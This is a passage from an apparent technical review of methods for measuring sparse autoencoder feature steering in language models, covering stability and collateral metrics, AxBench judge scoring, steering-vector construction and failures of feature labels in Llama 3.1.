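The computed part can still include responses that have little to do with the feature's meaning. For example, when an edit is long, normalisation shrinks everything else in the residual stream, which changes what the layers in between add. Steering with a random direction of the same length helps to estimate the size of these responses.

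Morise edited Llama 3.1 8B at layer 16 for a single token, then used SAEs at five layers from 16 to 31 to measure how far the features' firing rates were from those on a target set of questions. As the steering strength varied, this distance followed a smooth, roughly parabolic curve at every layer, with the minimum at a similar strength each time. Morise interprets this as a structured response in the later layers. But carry-over alone could produce similar curves, because the same added vector reaches all of these layers, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

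Morise also read layer 16 at the next token and concluded that little of the shift in the hidden state carries over. The architecture may guarantee this result. If the edit comes after layer 16, where the SAE reads, the next token can draw on the edited activation only in higher layers, and its own layer 16 activation could change only if the preceding word changed. A reading at layer 20 would have tested whether the edit affects the next token.

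### Measuring stability and collateral effects

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* examines whether it is possible to predict which features can be steered with few side effects. For each of 300 features per model, it added the feature's decoder vector once in a mix of contexts, including some that strongly activated the feature, some chosen at random and some in which the feature hardly fired.

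The first outcome is stability. Let $\Delta\ell_c$ be the change in all the model's logits in context $c$, and let $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ be its average over $n$ contexts. Signed stability is

$$\frac1n\sum_c\cos\big(\Delta\ell_c,\overline{\Delta\ell}\big).$$

Stability is 1 if steering pushes the logits in the same direction in every context. Absolute stability ignores the sign of each cosine, so effects in opposite directions along the same line also count as stable.

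The second outcome is the collateral count, the average number of features at a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05. The count covers a fixed panel of frequently active features, 1,024 of them in the Llama experiment. To compare features whose steering effects differ in size, the study divides the count by the average length of the logit change:

$$\text{collateral per unit of effect}=\frac{\text{collateral count}}{\text{mean of }\|\Delta\ell_c\|+\varepsilon},$$

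where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The study predicts these outcomes from four kinds of information:

- the SAE's geometry, including the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors and how crowded the decoder direction is
- how often and how strongly the feature fires
- which other features fire with it
- its direct effect on the logits if no later layer intervened

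A linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients combined these predictors. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured outcomes for features left out of the fit. The full set includes every predictor except activation strength.

| Model | Layers between edit and readout | Signed stability: activation strength only | Signed stability: geometry only | Signed stability: full set | Collateral count: activation strength only | Collateral count: geometry only | Collateral count: full set |
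|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | −0.02 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The full set of predictors predicted better than activation strength in every model, though only slightly for collateral in Gemma. The best single predictor of collateral was decoder crowding in GPT-2 (0.47) and the size of the direct logit effect in Pythia (0.39) and Llama (0.46). In Gemma, the length of the encoder vector was the best predictor of stability (0.35). A researcher would therefore have to refit the regression for each model and SAE.

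Carry-over could explain much of the success in predicting collateral. With $\alpha=1$ and a threshold of 0.05, an active later feature counts as changed if $w'_j\cdot d_i$ exceeds 0.05, even if the layers in between do nothing. A decoder direction with many close neighbours at one layer probably also overlaps with many encoder directions two layers later. Crowding could then predict collateral in GPT-2 even if it had nothing to do with how the model uses the feature. The problem may be worse in Pythia, where only one layer separates the edit from the readout. The study's predictors are motivated by the gradient of each later feature's activation, which includes the carried part. Subtracting the carried part for the whole panel would show how well the predictors work without it.

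Stability can mislead in a similar way. The edit's direct path to the logits pushes them in nearly the same direction in every context, while the later layers' response varies. A feature may therefore look stable because the later layers barely respond to it.

### Can a weak edit look clean?

A collateral count can be low because the edit is weak. If steering a feature at a strength of 1 shifts 100 others by 0.04 each, and that is below the threshold, the count is 0. At a strength of 2, each shift is 0.08, which is above the threshold, so the count is 100 even though the response is linear. Dividing by the size of the logit change doesn't fix this, because a count of 0 stays 0.

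The study repeated its GPT-2 measurements at several strengths. For a group of features predicted to steer cleanly, collateral per unit of effect rose from 0.76 at a strength of 0.5 to 1.71 at a strength of 1. If dividing by effect fully corrected for strength, the two values would be about equal. The study's main test gives 3.49 for what should be the same group at a strength of 1, so the ratio also seems to depend on details of the measurement.

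The threshold can also be so low that almost every active feature crosses it. This may have happened in Gemma, where the average count was between 14.4 and 15.1 for every group of features in the main tests. This narrow range suggests the count mostly reflects how many panel features are active in the contexts, not which feature the researcher steers.

Ratios are also unstable when the denominator is small. If a feature moves two others and has a logit effect of 0.2, its ratio is 10. An error of 0.1 in the effect would change the ratio to about 7 or 20. The study reduces this problem by averaging the counts and effects over contexts before dividing, and by using the logarithm of the ratio to rank features. The average effects in its main tests ranged from about 3.5 in GPT-2 to 38 in Pythia, so near-zero denominators are unlikely to explain the group differences.

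The denominator also counts adding the same number to every logit as an effect, even though this leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because Gemma's vocabulary is large, adding 0.067 to every logit gives a change of length 34, about the average that the study measured. A shift like this in every context would also raise stability. Subtracting the mean logit change before computing either measure would remove the shift.

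### When unrelated effects look consistent

Stability compares each effect with an average that includes the effect itself, so even unrelated effects have a positive stability. If $n$ effects have unit length and are all at right angles to one another, each has a dot product of $1/n$ with their average, which has length $1/\sqrt n$. The cosine between each effect and the average is therefore $1/\sqrt n$, which gives a stability of 0.25 for 16 contexts.

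Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid the problem by averaging the cosine over pairs of different contexts. If $S$ is the sum of the $n$ effects after rescaling each to length 1, this average is

$$C=\frac{\|S\|^2-n}{n(n-1)}.$$

For the unrelated effects above, $\|S\|^2=n$, so $C=0$. When all the effects have the same length, a signed stability of $R$ corresponds to $C=(nR^2-1)/(n-1)$.

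The correction makes little difference for GPT-2 but a large one for Gemma. On new contexts, the signed stability of the features predicted to be clean was 0.610 in GPT-2, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.37 between pairs. In Gemma it was 0.096. If the study steered each Gemma feature in all 256 test contexts, unrelated effects would score 0.063, and the average cosine between pairs would be about 0.005. The Gemma effects therefore have almost no common direction.

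*Pre-Intervention Prediction* also predicts cosines between pairs of contexts, which removes the bias as long as no effect is paired with itself. The full set's correlation with the signed version was 0.56 in GPT-2 and 0.59 in Pythia, nearly the same as its correlation with stability. In Gemma, the correlation was 0.40 with stability and 0.33 with the signed version. Pairing effects with themselves therefore inflates stability scores more than it distorts the ranking of features, since it raises every feature's score by a similar amount.

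The study also checked whether the predictors simply pick out features with large effects. It used a regression to remove the part of stability that effect size and natural activation explain, then predicted the rest. For absolute stability, the full set of predictors still reached correlations of 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.49 in Pythia and 0.29 in Llama, but only 0.01 in Gemma. The study doesn't report this check for collateral, where a weak edit is more likely to mislead.

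Absolute stability can also miss the case it is designed for, where steering moves the logits along one line but in opposite directions in different contexts. If the effects point one way in 60% of contexts and the opposite way in the rest, their average still lies on the line, so absolute stability is 1. If the split is even, the two groups cancel, and small noise determines the direction of the average. Absolute stability can then fall close to zero, although the effects still lie almost on one line. Hoang and colleagues handle this by finding the line that best fits all the effects, whichever way each one points.

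A feature with low stability can still steer well. Hoang and colleagues ablated features in Gemma 2 2B across many contexts and found that consistent effects in a single direction were rare in all three SAE designs they tested. Features for facts, such as a city's country, more often had effects that stayed within a few directions, while features involved in copying from the prompt or following its rules had mostly diffuse effects.

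Those diffuse features can matter a lot. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words and the model must give the right one. Ablating nine features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on examples that the model had answered correctly, while ablating similarly active random features left it at 93.6% on average. The correct label changes from prompt to prompt, so a feature that helps the model find it should promote different tokens each time, which would lower the feature's stability score.

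### Does screening find cleaner features?

*Pre-Intervention Prediction* also tested whether its predictions help choose features. It ranked held-out features by predicted stability minus predicted collateral, then steered the top and bottom groups on new text. The groups had 25 to 32 features each and similar predicted effect sizes. An asterisk marks differences that survive the stricter of the study's two corrections for multiple tests.

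| Model | Absolute stability, clean and messy groups | Collateral per unit of effect, clean and messy groups | Logit effect, clean and messy groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610, 0.538* | 3.49, 4.01 | 3.52, 3.80 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879, 0.803* | 0.682, 0.707 | 37.6, 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174, 0.214 | 0.433, 0.450* | 34.2, 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220, 0.212 | 0.209, 0.281* | 12.8, 12.8 |

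The Llama result is the best evidence that collateral can be predicted. The clean group had about a quarter less collateral per unit of effect, and the two groups' average effects were almost identical. In GPT-2, the collateral difference was significant only under the milder correction, and the clean group's effects were about 8% smaller. That difference in effect size was not statistically significant, but if the ratio of collateral to effect grows with effect size as quickly as it did between strengths of 0.5 and 1, the smaller effects could account for up to about two-thirds of the gap in collateral.

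In Pythia, the clean features moved 25.9 features in the panel, and the messy ones moved 23.3. The clean features had a slightly lower ratio only because their logit effects were larger. A researcher who wants to limit the total disturbance would prefer the features labelled messy.

The gains over random features were smaller. In GPT-2, the clean group's advantage in stability was 0.032 over random features, less than half of its advantage over the messy group. In Gemma, collateral per unit of effect was 0.433 for the clean group and 0.434 for random features. Screening in Gemma may help avoid the worst features, but it found none better than average.

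The study also repeated the Llama experiment with SAEs four times as wide. The full set still predicted the outcomes well, but the groups selected with it no longer differed significantly on absolute stability or collateral per unit of effect. A correlation across 300 features therefore does not guarantee that screening will produce a useful selection.

### Re-reading the generated text

Reading features during a steered run shows the model's internal state, which may differ from what the model goes on to write. Chalnev and colleagues measured effects on the writing itself. They first had the steered model generate text, and then passed that text through the unsteered model and its SAE. For feature $j$, the effect is

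$$y_j=\mathbb{E}_{\text{steered text}}[a_j]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered text}}[a_j],$$

where the averages run over all positions in the generated texts. The steering vector is absent from the second run, so it can't carry over into the readout.

They did this for all 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, generating 896 continuations of 32 tokens for each feature, or 28,672 tokens per feature and about 470 million in total. The method therefore takes far more compute than a next-token score, and it is still imprecise for rare features. A feature that normally fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about three times in 28,672 tokens, so a doubling of its frequency would be hard to distinguish from chance.

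One of the features fires on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". These were the largest effects of steering it:

| Responding feature | Change in average activation |
|---|---|
| No clear pattern, fires on 45% of tokens | 4.58 |
| The number two | 1.38 |
| The space before a number | 1.31 |
| The last digit of a year | 0.98 |
| The third digit of a year in the 2000s | 0.98 |

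Steering the month feature had its ten largest effects on other features. A year often follows a day and a month, so the steered model continues the text as though a month had just appeared. Similarly, steering a feature that fires on "say" raised the activation of a feature for "Hello". By contrast, steering a wedding feature raised its own average activation by 2.35 and that of a feature for wedding invitations by 2.42.

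If a researcher steered the month feature and read a later layer at the edited token, a month feature there would probably respond because the edit carries over to that layer. Re-reading the text shows that the model goes on to write years. Both measurements could be correct, but only the second describes what a user would see.

Chalnev and colleagues selected the month example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such features are. The measured effects also include feedback from the model processing its own output.

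### Why common features dominate

Raw differences are biased toward common features, as the first row of the table shows. A feature's average activation over all tokens is its firing frequency multiplied by its average strength when it fires. Suppose a common feature fires on 45% of tokens with an average strength of 30, so its average activation is 13.5. If steering makes it fire 10% more often, that average rises by 1.35. A rare feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens with an average strength of 20 has an average activation of 0.02. Even if steering makes it fire ten times as often, its average rises by only 0.18.

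Ranking features by raw difference therefore puts a modest change in sentence structure above a large change in topic. Dividing each difference by how much the feature's average varies between samples of unsteered text would make the comparison fairer, if there is enough text to estimate this variation for rare features.

Comparing a feature's response across steering experiments also helps show whether it responds to steering in general. Steering the wedding feature raised one common feature, which fires on 48% of tokens, by 1.06, and steering the "say" feature raised it by 1.48. These topics are so different that the response probably has little to do with either. The 45% feature rose by 1.57 under the "say" feature but by 4.58 under the month feature, so part of the larger rise seems specific to dates.

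### Using measured effects to build steering vectors

If steering with a feature's own direction makes the model write about something else, a different direction might produce the intended topic. Chalnev and colleagues search for one with a linear effect approximator, which predicts all the feature effects of a steering vector $x$ as

$$\hat y=xM+b.$$

The matrix $M$ has one column per feature, and $b$ contains the part of each effect that does not depend on the vector. They fitted both to measured effects of 50,000 decoder vectors from a larger SAE at the same layer. Their method, SAE-targeted steering, builds a vector for target feature $j$ from the column $M_j$:

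$$s=\frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|}-\frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}.$$

They then rescale $s$ to length 1. Among vectors of that length, the one built from the first term alone has the largest predicted effect on the target. The second term counteracts the features that tend to rise under any steering.

In an invented example, the residual stream has two dimensions, a London feature has column (0.6, 0.8), and a common feature has column (0.2, −0.1). Let $b=(0,0.5)$, so only the common feature tends to rise whatever the steering direction. Steering along London's column has a predicted effect of 1.0 on London and 0.54 on the common feature. Subtracting the second term and rescaling gives roughly (−0.23, 0.97). This new vector reduces the predicted effect on the common feature to 0.36, but it also reduces the predicted effect on London to 0.64.

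The formula ignores the target vector's predicted effects on most other features. Chalnev and colleagues also tried solving for a vector that would raise the target feature and leave the others unchanged, but that vector steered much worse. They think the simpler formula works because they matched the training vectors by loss, which reduces how much vectors with strong side effects contribute to $M_j$.

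To test the vectors, they had GPT-4o-mini rate the steered text for topic and coherence, and multiplied the two ratings. With each method at its best strength, the average score over nine topics in Gemma 2 2B was 0.36 for SAE-targeted steering, 0.22 for vectors made from differences between prompts, and 0.13 for the decoder direction. For London, the targeted vector scored 0.54 and the decoder direction 0.006. In Gemma 2 9B, the averages were 0.34 for SAE-targeted steering, 0.25 for the prompt-difference vectors, and 0.22 for the decoder direction.

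The improvement over decoder directions suggests that measured effects on text contain useful information that the SAE's weights lack. But some of the improvement may come from the subtracted term. Steering with that term alone raised the coherence rating from 0.64 to 0.72. It also made the model write more proper nouns, which the rating model may have scored as coherence. Subtracting the same term from each decoder direction would show how much of the improvement comes from choosing a better direction for the target.

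## Effects on generated text

Some researchers score whole outputs by having another language model rate the steered text, as Chalnev and colleagues did when they compared steering vectors on topic and coherence. Others count words or phrases. Whole outputs are the closest of these readouts to what a user sees, but their scores depend on the rater, the steering strength and how the researcher weighs a strong effect against damage to the text.

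### Keyword classifiers

A keyword classifier takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer for the same text. Khan and colleagues' search for refusal phrases is one example, and the lens-token count that Arad and colleagues call "generation success" works similarly.

A classifier that misses some refusals can still give a fair comparison if it misses the same share with and without steering. But steering may change how the model words its refusals, which can change the share the classifier misses. Suppose a model refuses 40% of prompts in both conditions, and the classifier detects 90% of the refusals without steering but only 50% with it. The measured refusal rate falls from 36% to 20%, although the actual rate stays the same.

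The remedy is to label a sample of outputs by hand at each strength, including zero. If the classifier finds a share $s$ of the real refusals and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other answers, a measured rate $q$ corresponds to a true rate of

$$\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

With $s=0.5$ and $f=0$, the measured 20% becomes 40% again.

Khan and colleagues removed incoherent outputs before computing refusal rates, which can make a damaging edit look effective. Suppose that at a strength of 5, 90 of 100 outputs are coherent and 20 of those are refusals. At a strength of 20, only 40 are coherent and 12 of those are refusals. The refusal rate among coherent outputs rises from 22% to 30%, even though the number of coherent refusals falls from 20 to 12. Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing by all 100 outputs and reporting the share of incoherent ones separately.

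### How AxBench scores a text

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) is a benchmark that compares SAE features with other ways of controlling a model. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and two in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The concepts are Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. A language model wrote each label after reading text that activates the feature.

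For each concept, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a set of ordinary user requests, and had the steered model write up to 128 tokens in response to each. GPT-4o-mini then gave every response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

- concept, for how well the response incorporates the concept
- instruct, for how closely the response relates to the instruction
- fluency, for how natural the writing is

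The judge prompts, which Arad and colleagues reproduce, define these ratings narrowly. The instruct rating measures only whether the response is on topic, so a wrong answer can get a 2. The concept rating doesn't depend on grammar or logical coherence.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

$$H=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

and is 0 if any rating is 0. Only five values are possible: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. Any text that avoids a zero rating therefore scores at least 1, so an average of 0.2 means that at least 80% of the texts failed completely on one of the three ratings.

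### Strong but incoherent text

Chalnev and colleagues multiplied their two ratings instead of taking a harmonic mean. The two rules can rank the same pair of outputs in opposite orders. Suppose both ratings run from 0 to 1. An output rated 0.9 and 0.3 has a higher product than one rated 0.5 and 0.5 (0.27 versus 0.25), but a lower harmonic mean (0.45 versus 0.50).

| Output | Concept | Coherence | Ordinary mean | Product | Harmonic mean |
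|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong effect, barely coherent | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Weak effect, partly coherent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The strong but barely coherent text comes out slightly ahead under the product but well behind under the harmonic mean. For two ratings, the harmonic mean equals the product divided by the ordinary mean, and the strong text's single high rating makes its ordinary mean large, which lowers its relative score. The ordinary mean itself is a poor choice here because a text that repeats one word could score 0.5 for the concept alone.

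If coherence falls to 0, the product and the harmonic mean of coherence and effect strength are both 0, however strong the effect is. So a feature that makes the model repeat "hair" gets the same score as a feature that does nothing. Combined scores therefore measure how useful steering is, which can differ greatly from how much it changes the output.

Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same ratings, give two examples. When they steered a feature labelled "China", the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The concept rating was 2, but the instruct rating was 0, so the overall score was 0. When they steered an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and added a warning to drink responsibly. This answer scored 1.5, although steering changed much less of it.

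Plotting the separate ratings against steering strength is a better way to measure sensitivity. Wu and colleagues did this and found that, for every method, the instruct rating fell steadily as strength increased. The concept rating rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising at the later ones.

### Choosing the strength

Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, each a multiple of the feature's maximum activation. They picked the strength with the best overall score on five of the ten instructions and reported its score on the other five.

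Without this split, the reported scores would be too high. Suppose a feature has a true success rate of 15% at each of the 14 strengths. If each strength were tested on five prompts and the results were independent, the highest observed success rate would average about 45%. Results at neighbouring strengths are usually similar, so the real bias would be smaller, but it would still favour methods with more settings to try. Prompting has no strength to tune, so it would not benefit.

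The split removes this bias, but with only five prompts for choosing among 14 strengths, the chosen strength may often be poor. Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 prompts per feature. They repeatedly chose the strength on 15 prompts and scored it on the other five, which gives a better choice and uses every prompt for testing.

They also describe AxBench as using a single strength for all features. That is a mistake, because Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept. A lack of individual tuning therefore can't explain the low scores of SAE features on AxBench:

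| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on examples of the concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to detect the concept and steer towards it. At layer 20 of the 9B model, at least 81% of the SAE-steered texts must have scored 0, whereas at least 54% of the prompted texts received no zero ratings.

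Part of the gap may come from the labels. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, so a feature may steer well towards something its label doesn't describe. They also tried choosing a feature for each concept by how well it separated labelled texts with and without the concept. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

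Clamping the features instead of adding their directions lowered the average from 0.165 to 0.088. This is surprising because a clamp far above a feature's natural maximum is almost the same as adding a constant. The paper's formula for clamping computes the current activation without the encoder's bias or threshold. If the code does the same, the edit would differ in size from a true clamp, which may explain some of the gap.

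### Does filtering by output score close the gap?

Arad and colleagues argued that SAEs did badly on AxBench because the benchmark included many features that barely affect the output. They steered the same features in Gemma 2 9B, then removed those with low output scores. A feature's output score measures how strongly steering it promotes its own lens tokens on one neutral prompt.

| Features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
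|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the new experiment | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The reported nearly threefold improvement matches the rise from 0.191 to 0.546 at layer 20. But 0.102 of that rise came before any filtering. The filter accounts for the other 0.253, an improvement by a factor of 1.9 over the unfiltered 0.293. At layer 31, the new experiment added 0.247 without a filter, and the strictest filter added only 0.083 more, so about three quarters of the improvement there did not come from selecting features.

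Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher unfiltered scores. Their experiment differed from the original in several ways:

| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Instructions | Alpaca-Eval | Different datasets for text, mathematics and code |
| Unit of strength | The feature's own maximum activation | The strongest activation of any feature in the prompt |
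| Reconstruction error | Kept | Dropped |
| Combined score | Harmonic mean for each text, then averaged | Ratings averaged over five texts, then combined |

The last difference, averaging the ratings across texts before taking the harmonic mean, can only raise the score. Suppose one steered text has ratings of 2 for concept, 0 for instruct and 2 for fluency, and another has 0, 2 and 2. Each text scores 0, so the average of their scores is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and the harmonic mean of those is 1.2. The pair therefore scores higher than a text rated 1 on everything, even though neither text does what a user wants.

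Here the average hides opposite results on different prompts. Combining the ratings for each text before averaging prevents this. Reporting the share of texts with each overall score would show more, because an average of 0.3 could come from every concept working occasionally or from a few concepts working nearly always.

The comparison with other methods is also uneven. At layer 31, the filtered features score 0.470 and ReFT-r1 scores 0.401, but the ReFT-r1 result comes from the original experiment, and its score with the new judge and averaging is unknown. At layer 20, Arad and colleagues say that filtered features reach 90.7% of the best representation-based method's score. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scores 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scores higher, at 0.630, and the filtered features reach 86.7% of that.

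### How many concepts survive the filter?

Arad and colleagues don't report how many of the 500 concepts at each layer pass each threshold, but the averages put an upper limit on the number. At layer 20, if a share $p$ of the concepts passes and averages 0.546, the average over all concepts must be at least $0.546p$, because no concept can score below 0. That average was 0.293, so $p$ is at most 54%, or about 268 concepts. The limit at layer 31 is 82%.

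The true number may be much smaller. In the earlier sample across all layers, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60% of features, and layer 20 is close to the middle of the model, where output scores tend to be low. A small number would also help explain why the average at layer 20 falls from 0.373 to 0.338 before rising to 0.546. If 30 concepts remained and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the average would be about 0.07.

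The score of 0.546 is an average over only the concepts that the filter kept, while the other methods' scores cover all 500. If we count each rejected concept as 0, the filtered average over all 500 can't exceed the unfiltered 0.293. A researcher can use the filter to decide which features to trust, but not to steer towards the concepts it rejects.

The surviving concepts may also be easier for every method. A feature passes the filter if steering with it promotes particular words, so the filter probably favours concepts with obvious vocabulary, and a prompt could also get the model to mention those. A fair comparison would score prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 on the same surviving concepts. Another would keep all 500 concepts and let the researcher look for a different feature whenever one fails the filter.

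### Starting from labels that people wrote

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen challenged AxBench's conclusion by labelling features with user-written tags, such as "baseball", from 11 Stack Exchange forums. A feature predicts a tag for a post if it fires on more than a chosen share of the post's tokens.

To score each match, they modified the F1 score, which rewards a feature for firing on most posts with the tag and on few others:

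$$F_1^c=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+w\,FP+FN},\qquad w=\frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of tagged posts on which the feature fires, $FN$ is the number of tagged posts it misses, and $FP$ is the number of untagged posts on which it fires. The tag's share of all posts is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a reference share, set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, the weight $w$ on each false positive is about 10.

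Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag. Feature A fires on 80 tagged posts and 80 untagged ones, while feature B fires on 40 tagged posts and 4 untagged ones. The ordinary F1 score is higher for A (0.62 versus 0.56). The modified score is higher for B (0.44 versus 0.16), so it gives more weight to how specific a feature is to the tag.

They kept tags with at least 50 posts, applied their output-score filter, and took the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each forum. They then steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32 and scored the text as in AxBench. For several forums, the average score was close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA. Prompting still did better overall, but steering and prompting were nearly equal on the concept rating alone.

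Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted their selection rules using results from layer 32 and seven of the forums, and left layer 17 and four forums untouched until the end, which is a reasonable check for overfitting. They also steered 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels and got scores similar to those in AxBench, so the new prompts and the better choice of strength don't explain the improvement.

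The comparison with LoRA is weaker than the comparison with prompting. Prompting was tested on the same tags and instructions as the features, but LoRA's score came from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting improved with the new tags, probably because "baseball" is easier for the model to follow than a long automatic label, and LoRA might improve too. The title's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines therefore needs a new test of those baselines on the Stack Exchange tags.

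As with the output-score filter, it matters how many concepts the method has to cover. AxBench requires a feature for every concept on its list, while Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the tags that some feature matches well. This may be why choosing features by detection helped in their experiment but not in AxBench, where even the best detector for a concept might be a poor match. Their method suits a researcher who wants reliable features for some concepts, but it may not find a suitable feature for a particular concept.

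### Errors by model judges

Jørgensen and Hansen found several texts in which the judge missed an effect that a person would notice. Each received a concept rating of 0:

| Feature's label | Effect on the text |
|---|---|
| Training | Drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth |
| Cavalry | Rewrote "The chicken is ready to eat" with a horse in place of the chicken |
| Spain | Wrote a code example with its comment in Spanish |
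| Ornithology | Described Walt Disney as a bird that grew up among finches and sparrows |

Correcting the concept rating wouldn't change the overall score for the first and third texts, because each also had a 0 on another rating. It would raise the overall scores of the cavalry and ornithology texts from 0 to at least 1. These errors therefore distort the concept rating more often than the overall score. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the judge makes such mistakes.

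In a small trial, students rated some aspects of the texts higher than GPT-4o-mini did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that GPT-4o-mini was a biased judge. They suggest giving the judge a few rated examples. Researchers could also have people rate a random sample of texts at each steering strength and publish how often the judge disagrees with them. Because Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini at its default temperature of 1, the same text can get different ratings on different runs. Averaging several ratings per text would reduce that noise.

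A judge can make the opposite mistake by rewarding a response for merely mentioning a concept. The alcohol warning after the French translation received the highest concept rating although it was irrelevant to the question. AxBench's prompting method is also designed to produce mentions, since its template includes an instruction to refer to the concept even where this seems out of context.

A mention may be all the researcher wants for a topic such as alcohol, but it isn't enough for a behaviour. A feature for flattery could make the model discuss flattery without flattering anyone, and a judge that checks for the concept might still give the text a 2. The rating instructions should therefore describe the behaviour. Researchers can test the judge with texts that mention the behaviour without showing it, and with texts that show it without naming it.

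The judge should also rate unsteered responses, without knowing which responses are steered. If 10% of unsteered answers to cooking questions mention alcohol, the same rate in steered answers isn't evidence that steering had an effect.

### Fragile steering in Llama 3.1

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers, and the basic result held. Steering with a coffee feature from layer 18 at a strength of 2 made the model continue "My favorite drink is" with text about coffee instead of margaritas. Features for regret, hypothetical statements and lists also had the effects described by their labels.

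Other features were less predictable:

| Feature's label | Prompt | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of tennis | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer at a strength of 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | Margarita | Coffee at 5, tea followed by coffee at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

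Ronge and colleagues conclude that steering is sensitive to small changes in strength. Their examples support a weaker claim, because each result is a single text sampled at a temperature of 0.5 with a fixed random seed. Suppose a strength of 1 raises the probability of "tennis" from 2% to 30% and leaves "soccer" at 25%. A single sample could contain "soccer" even though the feature is working as expected. Sampling many texts at each strength, or recording the probability of "tennis", would show whether increasing the strength really produces soccer first and then tennis.

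They also found that features in the middle layers steered best. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering in late layers had little effect. This is a qualitative impression from selected features. The pattern may partly reflect the unit used for steering strength, since residual norms differ between layers and decoder norms differ between features in these SAEs. Repeating the comparison with steering strength set to the same fraction of the residual norm in each layer would separate the effect of depth from the effect of strength.

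There is stronger evidence that feature labels can mislead. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues subtracted it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature evidently affects the letters "coff", since the meaning stayed the same but the word changed. A tester who used only prompts about drinks would have seen fewer mentions of coffee and concluded that the label was correct.

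Another feature's label referred to exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but the feature also fired on "exposure" in a passage about photography. Subtracting it removed the word from a text about camera settings. Three features at different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but steering them had different effects.

Automatic labels summarise the text that activates a feature, but a label for steering should come from steered text. One way to get such a label is to steer the feature on varied prompts, have a language model describe how the steered texts differ from unsteered ones without seeing the old label, and test the description on new prompts. The prompts should include cases where rival explanations predict different results, such as the coffin sentence.

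Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on steering for safety. That is fair, but their examples don't establish a failure rate. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B well, using SAEs from the same public collection, Llama Scope. But all 300 of the Llama features that Khan and colleagues tested reached the refusal threshold at some strength. This shows that the features can change what Llama writes, though the test only required more refusals, whatever the feature's label. The difficulty may be in predicting the change from the label, or in the quality of these SAEs. Testing another set of SAEs on the same model would help to tell which.

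## Comparing whole dictionaries

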